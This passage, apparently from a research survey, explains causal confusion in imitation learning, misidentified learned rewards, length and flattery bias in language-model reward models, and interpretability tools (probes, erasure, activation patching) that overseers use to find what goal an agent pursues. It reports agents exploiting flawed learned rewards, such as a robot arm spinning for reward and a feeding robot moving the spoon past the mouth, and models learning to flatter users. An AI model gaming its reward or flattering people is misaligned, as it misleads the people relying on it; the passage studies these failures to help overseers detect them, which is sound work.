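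Testing the rule on new recordings of the same driver doesn't expose the problem, because the light follows the driver's braking in those too. Once the network controls the car, its own actions determine whether the light is on, so the light no longer reflects any reaction to pedestrians.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results from Dequan Wang and colleagues that fit this explanation. The experiment, set in the video game GTA V, used two networks with the same design, but only one received the car's recent path as an extra input.

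| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the recorded actions, so the network with history predicted them better even though it drove worse. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this result, because it would have made the network's predictions worse on held-out recordings. A car's recent path reveals what the driver was just doing, much as the brake light does. However, the collision counts varied widely, and the experiment did not directly test whether the network was copying past actions.

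De Haan and colleagues tested this more directly by adding the expert's previous action to the input in five standard tasks. In three Atari games, they printed it on the screen as a small number. Imitators that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match those that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, seeing the previous action reduced the imitator's error on held-out demonstrations but also reduced the reward it earned when it played.

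### Searching over masks

Their remedy is to find out which inputs the expert uses. If the input has n separate variables, each of which either influences the expert's action or doesn't, there are 2^n possibilities. Each possibility corresponds to a mask G, a list of n ones and zeros.

The method first trains a single network that can act under any mask:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each input variable by its entry in the mask, which sets the hidden variables to zero. The network also receives the mask itself, so it can distinguish a hidden variable from one whose true value is zero. During training, each example gets a new random mask, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the visible variables. After training, choosing a mask produces a policy that can use only the variables that mask leaves visible.

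The next step is to find the right mask, and there are two ways to do it:

- **Expert queries.** The experimenter lets the network act under various masks, picks out the situations where the masks lead to the most different actions, and asks the expert what to do there. The best mask is the one whose policy agrees most with the expert.
- **Trial episodes.** The experimenter runs whole episodes under different masks and records the total reward. This suits cases where the expert isn't available, or where it would be dangerous to put a human driver in the situations concerned.

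Trying every mask soon becomes impractical, since 30 variables allow about a billion masks. The method instead gives each variable a weight, estimated by a linear regression of the scores on the masks tried so far. It tries masks with high total weight more often and returns the most probable one at the end. In the driving example, episodes with the light visible would go badly, so the light's weight would fall. This method assumes that each variable contributes to the score independently of the others.

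De Haan and colleagues also checked whether statistics on the recordings could replace these experiments. In MountainCar, a task where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, they measured how much information each variable carries about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action, which the expert ignores, carried 0.654. A standard causal discovery algorithm would test how much information each variable adds once the previous state and action are known, and these amounts were 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits. The current state follows almost entirely from the previous state and action, so it adds almost nothing, and the algorithm would wrongly rule out all three variables as causes of the expert's action.

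In tens of episodes, the search by trial episodes found the correct mask in MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and performed nearly as well as an imitator without the misleading input. GAIL, a method that trains an imitator until a second network can't distinguish its runs from the expert's, did not seem to suffer from causal confusion, but it needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Expert queries also improved performance in both tasks, but they didn't work in the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

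In the Atari games, a mask over pixels can't separate a ball from a printed digit, so De Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers, each ideally describing a separate property. In Pong, they then replaced the numbers that the search had marked as irrelevant and turned the result back into pictures. The printed digit changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

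They tested how much this separation matters by mixing MountainCar's three inputs so that each contained some of the car's state and some of the previous action. The figures below are rewards, so higher is better.

| Search | Separate variables | Mixed variables |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trial episodes | −137 | −145 |
| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

With mixed inputs, no mask can hide the previous action without also hiding some of what the expert uses.

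A successful search identifies the causes of the expert's action, which are usually cues. It might show that the driver brakes for pedestrians, but not whether the driver wants to avoid hurting them or to avoid a fine. The search also needs cases in which the possible causes would lead to different actions. In CoinRun, the experimenter could supply them by asking an expert what to do when the coin is away from the end of the level.

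### Masking a finished policy

De Haan and colleagues use masks to train better imitators, but an overseer could adapt the idea to find what causes a trained policy's actions. This needs neither an expert nor a reward, because the overseer can change one input and see whether the action changes. A variable that influences the policy but not the expert is a wrong cue.

The overseer should replace each hidden variable's value with its value from another recorded frame, picked at random, rather than set it to zero as de Haan and colleagues do. Their network was trained with masks, but an ordinary network would treat a speed of zero as a sign that the car had stopped. In the invented driving data, the light is on in 10% of frames, so the swap changes it in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of them. A policy that follows the light would therefore change its action in 18% of frames, while one that depends only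 on pedestrians would never change it.

Changing one variable at a time can miss a backup cue. Suppose a policy brakes if the brake light is on or if a pedestrian is close. When both are true, switching off the light or removing the pedestrian alone has no effect. The overseer has to change both at once to see that the policy depends on them. Some changes also create unfamiliar situations, such as a brake light that comes on while the car accelerates, which makes the policy's reaction harder to interpret.

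In CoinRun, the overseer could erase the coin from the picture but leave it in the game. This would test whether seeing the coin affects the agent's moves, while the episode would still end in the same place.

### Choosing the starting state

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, find misleading inputs just by choosing the state in which each demonstration starts. They don't need to ask the expert questions or measure reward.

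Later in a demonstration, almost every variable is correlated with every other because they share a past. At the start, nothing has happened yet, so if the experimenter sets the starting state at random, a feature of the first picture can be correlated with that state only if the state affects it. For example, a light that shows the previous action should be unrelated to where the car starts.

For each feature in the picture, the method searches for a state variable that is statistically related both to that feature at the start and to one of the expert's actions soon afterwards. If it finds none, it masks the feature. Otherwise it keeps the feature as a possible cause. Pfrommer and colleagues claim no more than this, and do not treat the state variable as an instrument, because the variable can also influence the action through other features.

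They prove that, given unlimited demonstrations, the method almost surely never masks a feature that the expert uses. Among other things, the proof assumes that the expert's way of reacting doesn't change over time and that the expert uses only features that depend on the underlying state. The random starting states must also cover every possible combination, so in CoinRun they would have to include levels where the coin isn't at the end.

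Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target. In the cart task, a coloured square in the corner of the picture showed the previous action, and the method correctly masked it. In both tasks, the resulting imitators did much better than ordinary ones. They came close to imitators trained on pictures where the researchers had covered the misleading signal by hand. A gap remained for the arm, probably because the features extracted from the pictures were still partly mixed.

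### Asking the teacher to mark what matters

Human teachers usually know what they are paying attention to, and they can tell a robot. In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues consider a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands next to the cup. The robot could learn to reach for the cup or for the place beside the bowl, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not determine which it learns.

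In this method, the teacher sticks small markers on the relevant objects and gives spoken instructions, such as "pick up the cup", during the demonstration. Software finds the objects the teacher marked or mentioned and blacks out the rest of the picture. The robot learns its policy from these masked pictures and also learns to predict the markers' positions. Another network then learns to extract the same features from the full picture, so the finished robot works without markers or instructions.

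In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a red block that was on the left or right of a table in every demonstration. After 120 demonstrations, the robot trained with CIVIL picked up a block in the middle almost every time, while robots trained by other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the right cue, because CIVIL also trained on extra pictures of randomly arranged scenes, labelled with the block's position, which gave it more information about blocks in new places.

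Dai and colleagues also asked ten people to teach a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each person had five minutes to teach with CIVIL and five with ordinary imitation. People gave about nine demonstrations with CIVIL, which also required them to place markers and talk, and about eleven with ordinary imitation. The researchers pooled the demonstrations and trained on about seven minutes' worth from each method. The robot succeeded more than 77% of the time when trained with CIVIL, compared with about 40% for ordinary imitation. Eight of the ten people had worked with robots before, so complete beginners might find it harder to choose what to mark.

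The markers show the robot which cues the teacher considers relevant. An overseer would still have to move the bowl away from the cup to check whether the trained robot relies on those cues.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

A wrong cue can also enter before anyone trains the agent, if the reward itself is learned. Designers often can't write down a formula for what they want, so they show people pairs of runs and ask which is better. A network then learns a reward function r that predicts the answers. The standard formula for the probability that someone prefers run B to run A is

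P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two runs. An agent then trains on the learned reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for causal confusion that arises while learning the reward.

The fullest study of the problem is *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* by Tien, He and colleagues (2022). They generated 52,326 comparisons between pairs of runs for each of three simulated robot tasks, using a known true reward to decide which run was better. They could then check what the network had learned against that reward.

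| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

An agent can fail because its reward is wrong or because it trained badly. To separate these explanations, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score two agents, one trained on it and one trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, the first agent scored 277 and the second scored 124, even though the second fed the person far more reliably. The first agent had therefore trained successfully on a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour.

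In the feeding task, the learned reward didn't account for which side of the mouth the spoon was on. In a simplified version, x is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth. The true reward behaves like −|x|, which is highest when x is zero, but the learned reward behaved like −x. The two are identical when the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in nearly all the runs the network learned from. Behind the head, x is negative and the learned reward keeps rising, so the robot gets more reward by moving the spoon past the person's mouth.

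In the reaching task, the robot arm folded up and spun. Fast movement had been slightly correlated with high reward in the comparisons, so the learned reward gave it a small positive weight. Spinning produced speeds far beyond those in the comparisons, so even this small weight produced a large reward. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test comparisons, but no arm in those comparisons spun as fast.

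These failures have the same structure as the brake light failure. The learned function is accurate on data that somebody else produced, but an agent that acts on it produces new data, in which the correlation no longer holds. Accuracy on held-out comparisons also poorly predicted which learned reward would work better. When Tien and colleagues added some realistic kinds of noise to the preferences, accuracy stayed the same or rose, but the trained agents did far worse.

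Masking irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's joint angles and speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, because the reward relied on the right variable in the wrong way, and a mask can only hide a variable or leave it visible. Hiding a relevant variable hurt performance. When the learned reward had no information about the food itself, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view still succeeded 99% of the time.

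Unlike the reward in CoinRun, these learned rewards were misspecified. An agent trained on a misspecified reward may also learn the wrong goal from it, pursuing something that merely accompanied that reward in training. Testing the reward function shows what training encourages, but the overseer still has to test the agent to find out what it pursues.

### Length and flattery

Developers train language models in a similar way. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose longer or more flattering answers, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery.

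The direct way to test for this is to change an answer's length, leave everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, write the requirement as

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′.

Here z is the value of the attribute that should not matter, and T(z) is the question and answer as they would have been with that value. T(z′), the version with a different value, is hard to produce. Cutting a 100-word answer to 50 words usually removes some of what it said, so the missing content might justify a lower score. Making an answer clearer also often changes its length.

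An overseer could reduce the problem by comparing two rewrites. A language model would shorten a long answer, then lengthen the short version again. Changes that any rewriting introduces, such as a blander style, should then affect both versions. An earlier method called RATE also corrects for the effects of rewriting when estimating how much an attribute affects a reward model's scores.

Wang and colleagues sort existing answers into groups by length instead of rewriting them, and add a training penalty when the distribution of scores differs between groups. Under their causal assumptions, a model that ignores length should produce the same distribution for every group, but a model that does so could still use length. They also tried a conditional version that compares the groups separately among the answers people chose and among those they rejected.

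The difference between the two versions matters in their flattery experiment, where they added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer with probability 80% and to the rejected answer with probability 20%. Suppose a perfect reward model gives every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer 0. Answers with the phrase then average 0.8 and answers without it average 0.2, so the simple penalty would penalize even this model. Among the chosen answers alone, the average is 1 with or without the phrase, so the conditional penalty would not penalize it.

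They then trained language models on the resulting rewards, sampled 50 answers to each test question, and counted the questions for which all 50 answers contained the phrase:

| Reward model | Questions with the phrase in all 50 answers |
|---|---|
| Standard | 92.67% |
| Simple penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The improvement is large, but the measure is lenient, because a question with the phrase in 49 answers would not count. The user's suggested answers were also correct, so agreeing with them was not a mistake. The experiment therefore shows less reliance on a stock phrase but doesn't test whether a model would endorse a user's error.

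In their length experiment, Wang and colleagues used ordinary preference data without planting a correlation. They compared each trained language model with the starting model. Models trained with either version of their penalty generally did better in this comparison than those trained with a standard reward model and a simple length penalty. Reward models with a stronger penalty also ranked shorter answers higher.

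The conditional penalty can reduce accuracy as well as bias. In one test, the models learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative from data in which every positive review mentioned music. The conditional penalty cut the measured bias from 13.49 to 2.86, but it also lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned music from 74% to 56%. The simple penalty raised that accuracy to 88% but only cut the bias to 9.52.

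### Repairs that do not name the wrong cue

Wang and colleagues' penalty requires developers to specify in advance which attributes should not matter. Crome, the method Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, starts instead from the attributes that should matter. A language model lists qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

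These rewrites have the usual problem, since a more accurate answer may also be longer. Crome deals with this by attaching the same two answers to an unrelated question. If both were about vaccines and the new question is about baking bread, neither is any use, however accurate or long it is. The reward model learns to treat them as a tie by minimising

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. This quantity is smallest when the scores are equal, so a reward model that prefers the longer answer regardless of the question pays a price.

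Srivastava and colleagues also tried two other kinds of tie. For one, they paraphrased an answer, which could accidentally change its quality. For the other, they rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its original style, but the match was never perfect. All three kinds made the reward models more robust than training without ties. Ties using unrelated questions worked best on the standard test, and ties with matched content worked best on reworded answers.

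On the standard test, RewardBench, a model trained with Crome chose the better answer 87.84% of the time, compared with 81.22% for an ordinary reward model and 82.54% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. Another test, reWordBench, changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing the meaning, and Crome did better on 21 of its 23 kinds of change. But Crome's accuracy fell by 19.78% from RewardBench to reWordBench, against 21.54% for RRM. Crome's drop was only slightly smaller, so much of its lead on reWordBench reflects better accuracy in general.

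Training on the ties may also be less effective than it seems, because a reward model could learn to give every irrelevant answer the same low score and still favour length when both answers are relevant. Comparing its scores for longer and shorter answers to the same question, matched for quality, would test for this.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), by Yang, Yang and colleagues, introduces CausalRM, which divides the reward model's internal summary of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. It does this without editing answers or listing good and bad attributes. Only the causal part can affect the score, and a penalty limits how much information it carries. A second network learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while training adjusts the summary to make this as hard as possible. The two parts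 together must still be enough to reconstruct the original summary, so that the method doesn't simply discard information.

Yang and colleagues found that their reward models were less sensitive to length and flattery, and that language models trained on them improved in mathematics and dialogue. But nothing in the training objective identifies length as a wrong cue. If length helps to predict what people choose, training tends to keep it in the causal part, and removing predictive information from the non-causal part strengthens this tendency. The method should work best when the quality of an answer predicts people's choices so well that length adds little.

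Length is sometimes a cause of raters' choices. Wang and colleagues allow for this in their causal graph, with a direct arrow from length to the rater's decision. A reward model that learned the causes of those decisions perfectly would reward length, because the raters did. To prevent this, the designers have to decide that length should not count, and they cannot derive that decision from any analysis of the raters' choices.

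## Reading and changing the network's internal variables

An agent that heads for the coin must first work out the coin's position from the pixels. That position is represented somewhere in the network's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. An overseer with access to the trained network can look for such quantities and change them without changing the game. This is useful when the game is hard to edit, or when nobody can build a level that separates the intended goal from the proxy.

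The weakest test only reads a variable. Stronger tests erase it, replace it with its value from another input, or set it to a value the overseer chooses.

### Probing

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a variable from a network's internal activations. To look for the coin's position, an overseer would record the activations h at one layer in many levels, label each recording with the coin's position, and fit

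ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where W and b are learned and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe predicts well in new levels, that layer contains information about the coin.

This establishes a correlation, but later layers may never use the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes several ways this happens. The information may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may respond to something that merely correlates with the variable, or be flexible enough to compute the variable on its own. The correlation problem is unavoidable in CoinRun's training levels, because a probe for the coin's position works equally well as a probe for the end of the level.

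One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. Barez and colleagues also recommend using the simplest probe that works.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applied probes to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, while it moved towards a goal square in a grid written as text. A nonlinear probe identified what was in each square with about 70% accuracy. Even in the largest grids, its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average.

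The study then compared the model's mistakes with this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the map, but the figure fell to 37.4% in the most maze-like grids. Mistakes that are right in the map may reflect poor information about the grid instead of a different goal, and behaviour alone can't show which. The same check would help with an agent that runs past a coin in the open because it only recognises coins next to a wall. These percentages are hard to interpret without a chance level, because there are only four moves and an arbitrary wrong map would also make some mistakes look right.

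### Erasing a variable

Erasing a variable tests whether the network needs it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, start with a linear probe. In the simplest case it reads the variable along a single direction w, and they remove that direction from the activations:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

They train another probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common class. They then run the rest of the network on the remaining activations.

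They tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. The table shows four of the properties they erased just before the word-prediction step. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest class | Word prediction before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
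| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing that information from the network's internal variables did not harm word prediction. Across all six properties studied, probe accuracy didn't correlate with how much erasure damaged word prediction.

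The random control matters most when a property takes up many directions. Erasing each word's grammatical role removed 738 directions and cut word-prediction accuracy to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions cut it to 12.3%, so most of the drop came from the number of directions removed.

A network may use a variable even if erasing it does no harm. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing the boundaries did lower accuracy, by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points. Barez and colleagues add that a network may hold a second copy of the information, and that erasure may leave traces or damage other variables.

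Erasing information also reveals little about which way it steers the agent. If an agent moves aimlessly once the coin's position is erased, the network needed that information, but it might have used it to find the end of the level. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) distinguishes removing information from modifying it. Changing the network's representation of the coin's position from right to left gives a more specific prediction, because an agent that pursues the coin should then go left.

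### Patching and setting activations

Activation patching replaces some of a network's internal activations with those from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations of one component, then inserts them while running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

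A patch can also be confined to one direction v, a vector of length 1. To patch from input A into input B, the researcher computes

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v,

which changes the activations along v and leaves everything else as it was in B.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also patched the language model in the grid, inserting activations from grids where the goal or the agent was in a different place. The probes had read the map from activations at certain positions in the text, but patching a single layer at those positions had no effect. Patches changed the model's moves only when they covered all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid itself or immediately before the action.

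Setting an activation by hand gives the overseer still more control, because the value need not come from any recorded input. It also tests whether the overseer understands the activations well enough to predict the result. But the edit may put the network in a state it would never reach by itself, or change more than the overseer intended.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, checked for such side effects. Their network has 192 hidden numbers and predicts the motion of two colliding objects. A single edit, confined to four directions, changed one object's velocity, and the network then correctly predicted the next 12 steps of the altered motion without further help. Edits to an object's position failed the tests for changing only the intended quantity, so a method that works for one variable may not work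 for another, even in the same small network.

### The maze agent's two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed internal study of goal misgeneralization. It examines one of Langosco and colleagues' mouse-and-cheese agents, which was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues first recorded the agent's behavior in 5,239 mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Each of these mazes had a "decision square", where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top right corner.

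The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. A regression on three features of the maze was right 82.4% of the time:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner contributed most, and without it accuracy fell to 75.9%. The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square is surprising because an ideal agent's choice would depend only on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it. But the two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated, and the straight-line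 effect vanished in several agents trained with other cheese regions.

These results show that the agent pursues both the cheese and the corner, depending on the maze, so asking which one it pursues is a badly posed question. An overseer who tested it only with cheese near the corner would conclude that it pursues cheese, and one who tested it only with distant cheese might conclude that it pursues the corner.

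An agent could choose differently in different mazes without having two goals that switch on and off. It could put fixed values on the cheese and the corner, and discount each by the number of steps needed to reach it. The data are some evidence against this simple account, because the number of steps from the decision square to the corner did not, by itself, predict the choice better than the baseline.

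### Eleven channels and one activation

Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network, which has 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, its 32,768 activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. The researchers visually identified 11 channels whose activations followed the cheese when it moved. In channel 55, for example, the positive activations appeared where the cheese was.

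To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with activations from other mazes. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should often change the agent's choice. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese position differed and in 11% when it was the same.

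The channels therefore carry the cheese's position, and the agent uses it, but the 11% suggests that they also carry something else. A second measurement, which averages the change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, supports this.

| Patched channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

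Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position differed. But most of their effect was present even when the position was the same, and Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than they would expect under their hypothesis. The average includes many squares where the cheese's position doesn't affect the best move, which may hide larger changes at the squares where it does.

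The researchers also edited the network by hand. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. The edit worked best near the route from the agent's starting point to the top right corner. The agent sometimes ignored distant targets, just as it sometimes ignores distant cheese.

To measure this control, they removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. For each target, they calculated the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each step along the direct path. In one size of maze, the overall average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These averages are per step, so the probability of following a whole path is lower. An agent that took the right step with probability 0.647 each time would complete a ten-step path without an error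 only about 1% of the time.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of registering and pursuing cheese outside the 11 channels. An overseer who disabled those channels and concluded that the agent no longer pursued cheese could be wrong.

### Hiding the cheese or removing the desire for it

Mini and colleagues also edited the whole layer at once. They recorded its activations with the cheese in the maze and without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". In 100 test mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding it had no effect.

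The subtraction seems mostly to hide the cheese at one location, which would change what the agent perceives but not its goal of reaching the cheese. In many mazes, the agent behaved after the subtraction just as it did when there was no cheese to see. The vector worked in other mazes only when their cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

A "top right vector" had a similarly one-sided effect. The researchers computed it by comparing an ordinary maze with one where a path led further into the corner. Adding it made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go there. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which suggests that the network uses at least partly separate computations for the two destinations.

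### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) changed how an agent reached its goal, whereas researchers in the maze study changed where the agent went. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Planning ahead helps because a box pushed into the wrong place can make the level unsolvable. The network had no built-in component for planning.

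Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Probes that read the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave the network more time to compute.

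To test whether the agent follows these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. The probe for a class k, such as "never" or "down", has a weight vector w_k for reading the activations g at a square, and the edit adds that vector:

g′ = g + w_k.

They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size. Each percentage below is an average over five sets of vectors, in 200 levels of each type.

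| Edited layer | Agent's own route: trained probes | Agent's own route: random | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits to the agent's own route are convincing in every layer, but for boxes the margin in the first layer is much smaller. Some random vectors must also have worked quite well, because their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's own route. Perhaps any strong disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it.

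These variables describe a means, and the study wasn't designed to identify the goal, but it does offer a clue. The edits marked only the start of the long route, yet the agent found the rest and still got every box onto a target. We would expect this if the route mattered to the agent only as a way of solving the level. The behavior is equally consistent with the agent pursuing a proxy that always accompanies a solved level, such as the end of the episode.

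### Matching a network to a causal graph

Causal abstraction uses patching to test an explanation systematically. The researcher draws a small causal graph, such as "the coin's side determines which way the agent goes", and picks activations that may represent the coin's side in the network. The researcher then swaps those activations between many pairs of inputs. After each swap, the network should do what the graph predicts when the coin's side is set to its value in the other input. If it does so for all the pairs, the graph is an accurate simplification of the network, at least for those inputs.

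A related test, causal scrubbing, checks whether the details an explanation treats as irrelevant really are. It replaces activations with those from any other input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should stay the same. Mini and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they patched in activations from inputs with the cheese in the same place.

Consider a hypothetical version of CoinRun in which the coin and the end are always on the same side, sometimes both left and sometimes both right. No level separates the two goals. The overseer takes a level with both on the right and patches in activations from a level with both on the left:

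| Agent | No patch | Only the coin's activations patched | Only the end's activations patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the coin | Right | Left | Right |
| Follows the end | Right | Right | Left |

The patch creates a case inside the network that distinguishes the two goals, which the game never does. The right activations are hard to find because, in these levels, any activation that tracks the coin also tracks the end of the level. Altered screenshots with the coin moved or painted out would help, and these needn't be playable levels. If the network has merged the coin and the end into a single variable, the overseer can't patch them separately.

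A variable may also be spread over many activations instead of having its own channels. Distributed alignment search therefore looks for directions in activation space. It uses the same kind of optimisation as training to find a direction along which patches have the effect the graph predicts.

### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues show that such a search can find a direction the network doesn't use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number x it receives:

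hidden units = (x, 0, x)
output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit.

Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first unit also contains x, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

If the input is 3 and we patch in the value from an input of 5 along a direction that mixes the first two units equally, the hidden units change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, exactly as it would for an input of 5, although neither changed unit carries information to the output in normal operation. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which does not affect the output, and transfers part of it to the second, which is normally dormant.

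The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The task is to complete a sentence that names two people, such as Mary and John, and then breaks off where John is giving something to somebody. The model answers "Mary", the name that appears only once, and relies partly on whether that name came first or second. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this order in the main stream of activations, which every layer reads and adds to, and another inside a component of layer 8 that, according to earlier research, hardly contributes to the task.

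They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model on average preferred the wrong name.

| Patched place | All its activations | The direction found | The direction without its unread part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main stream | 124% | 141% | 128% |
| Component of layer 8 | −8% | 47% | 14% |

When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the next step doesn't read, the direction kept nearly all its effect in the main stream but lost most of it in the layer 8 component. Patching that whole component didn't reduce the preference at all, which is another warning sign.

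The distinction between unread and dormant units depends partly on how one describes the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that, in the three-unit example, a different choice of axes would make the misleading direction look like the real one. They argue that this matters less in a real network, where changing the axes this way would require mixing the activations of separate components.

The result matters for any overseer who searches for a "coin direction". An agent that ignores coins may still register them in activations that don't affect its actions. A search for a direction that makes the agent follow the coin could combine those activations with a dormant direction that turns the agent left. The patched agent would then follow the coin, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that the original agent did too. Mini and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because they replaced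 whole channels, chosen by eye, and didn't search for directions that worked.

### Several explanations for one network

A search that allows complicated mappings between a network and a causal graph can almost always find a match. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 finding by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even an untrained network with random weights to whatever causal graph the researcher chooses. A good match is therefore informative only if the mapping is simple or also holds for inputs that weren't used to find it.

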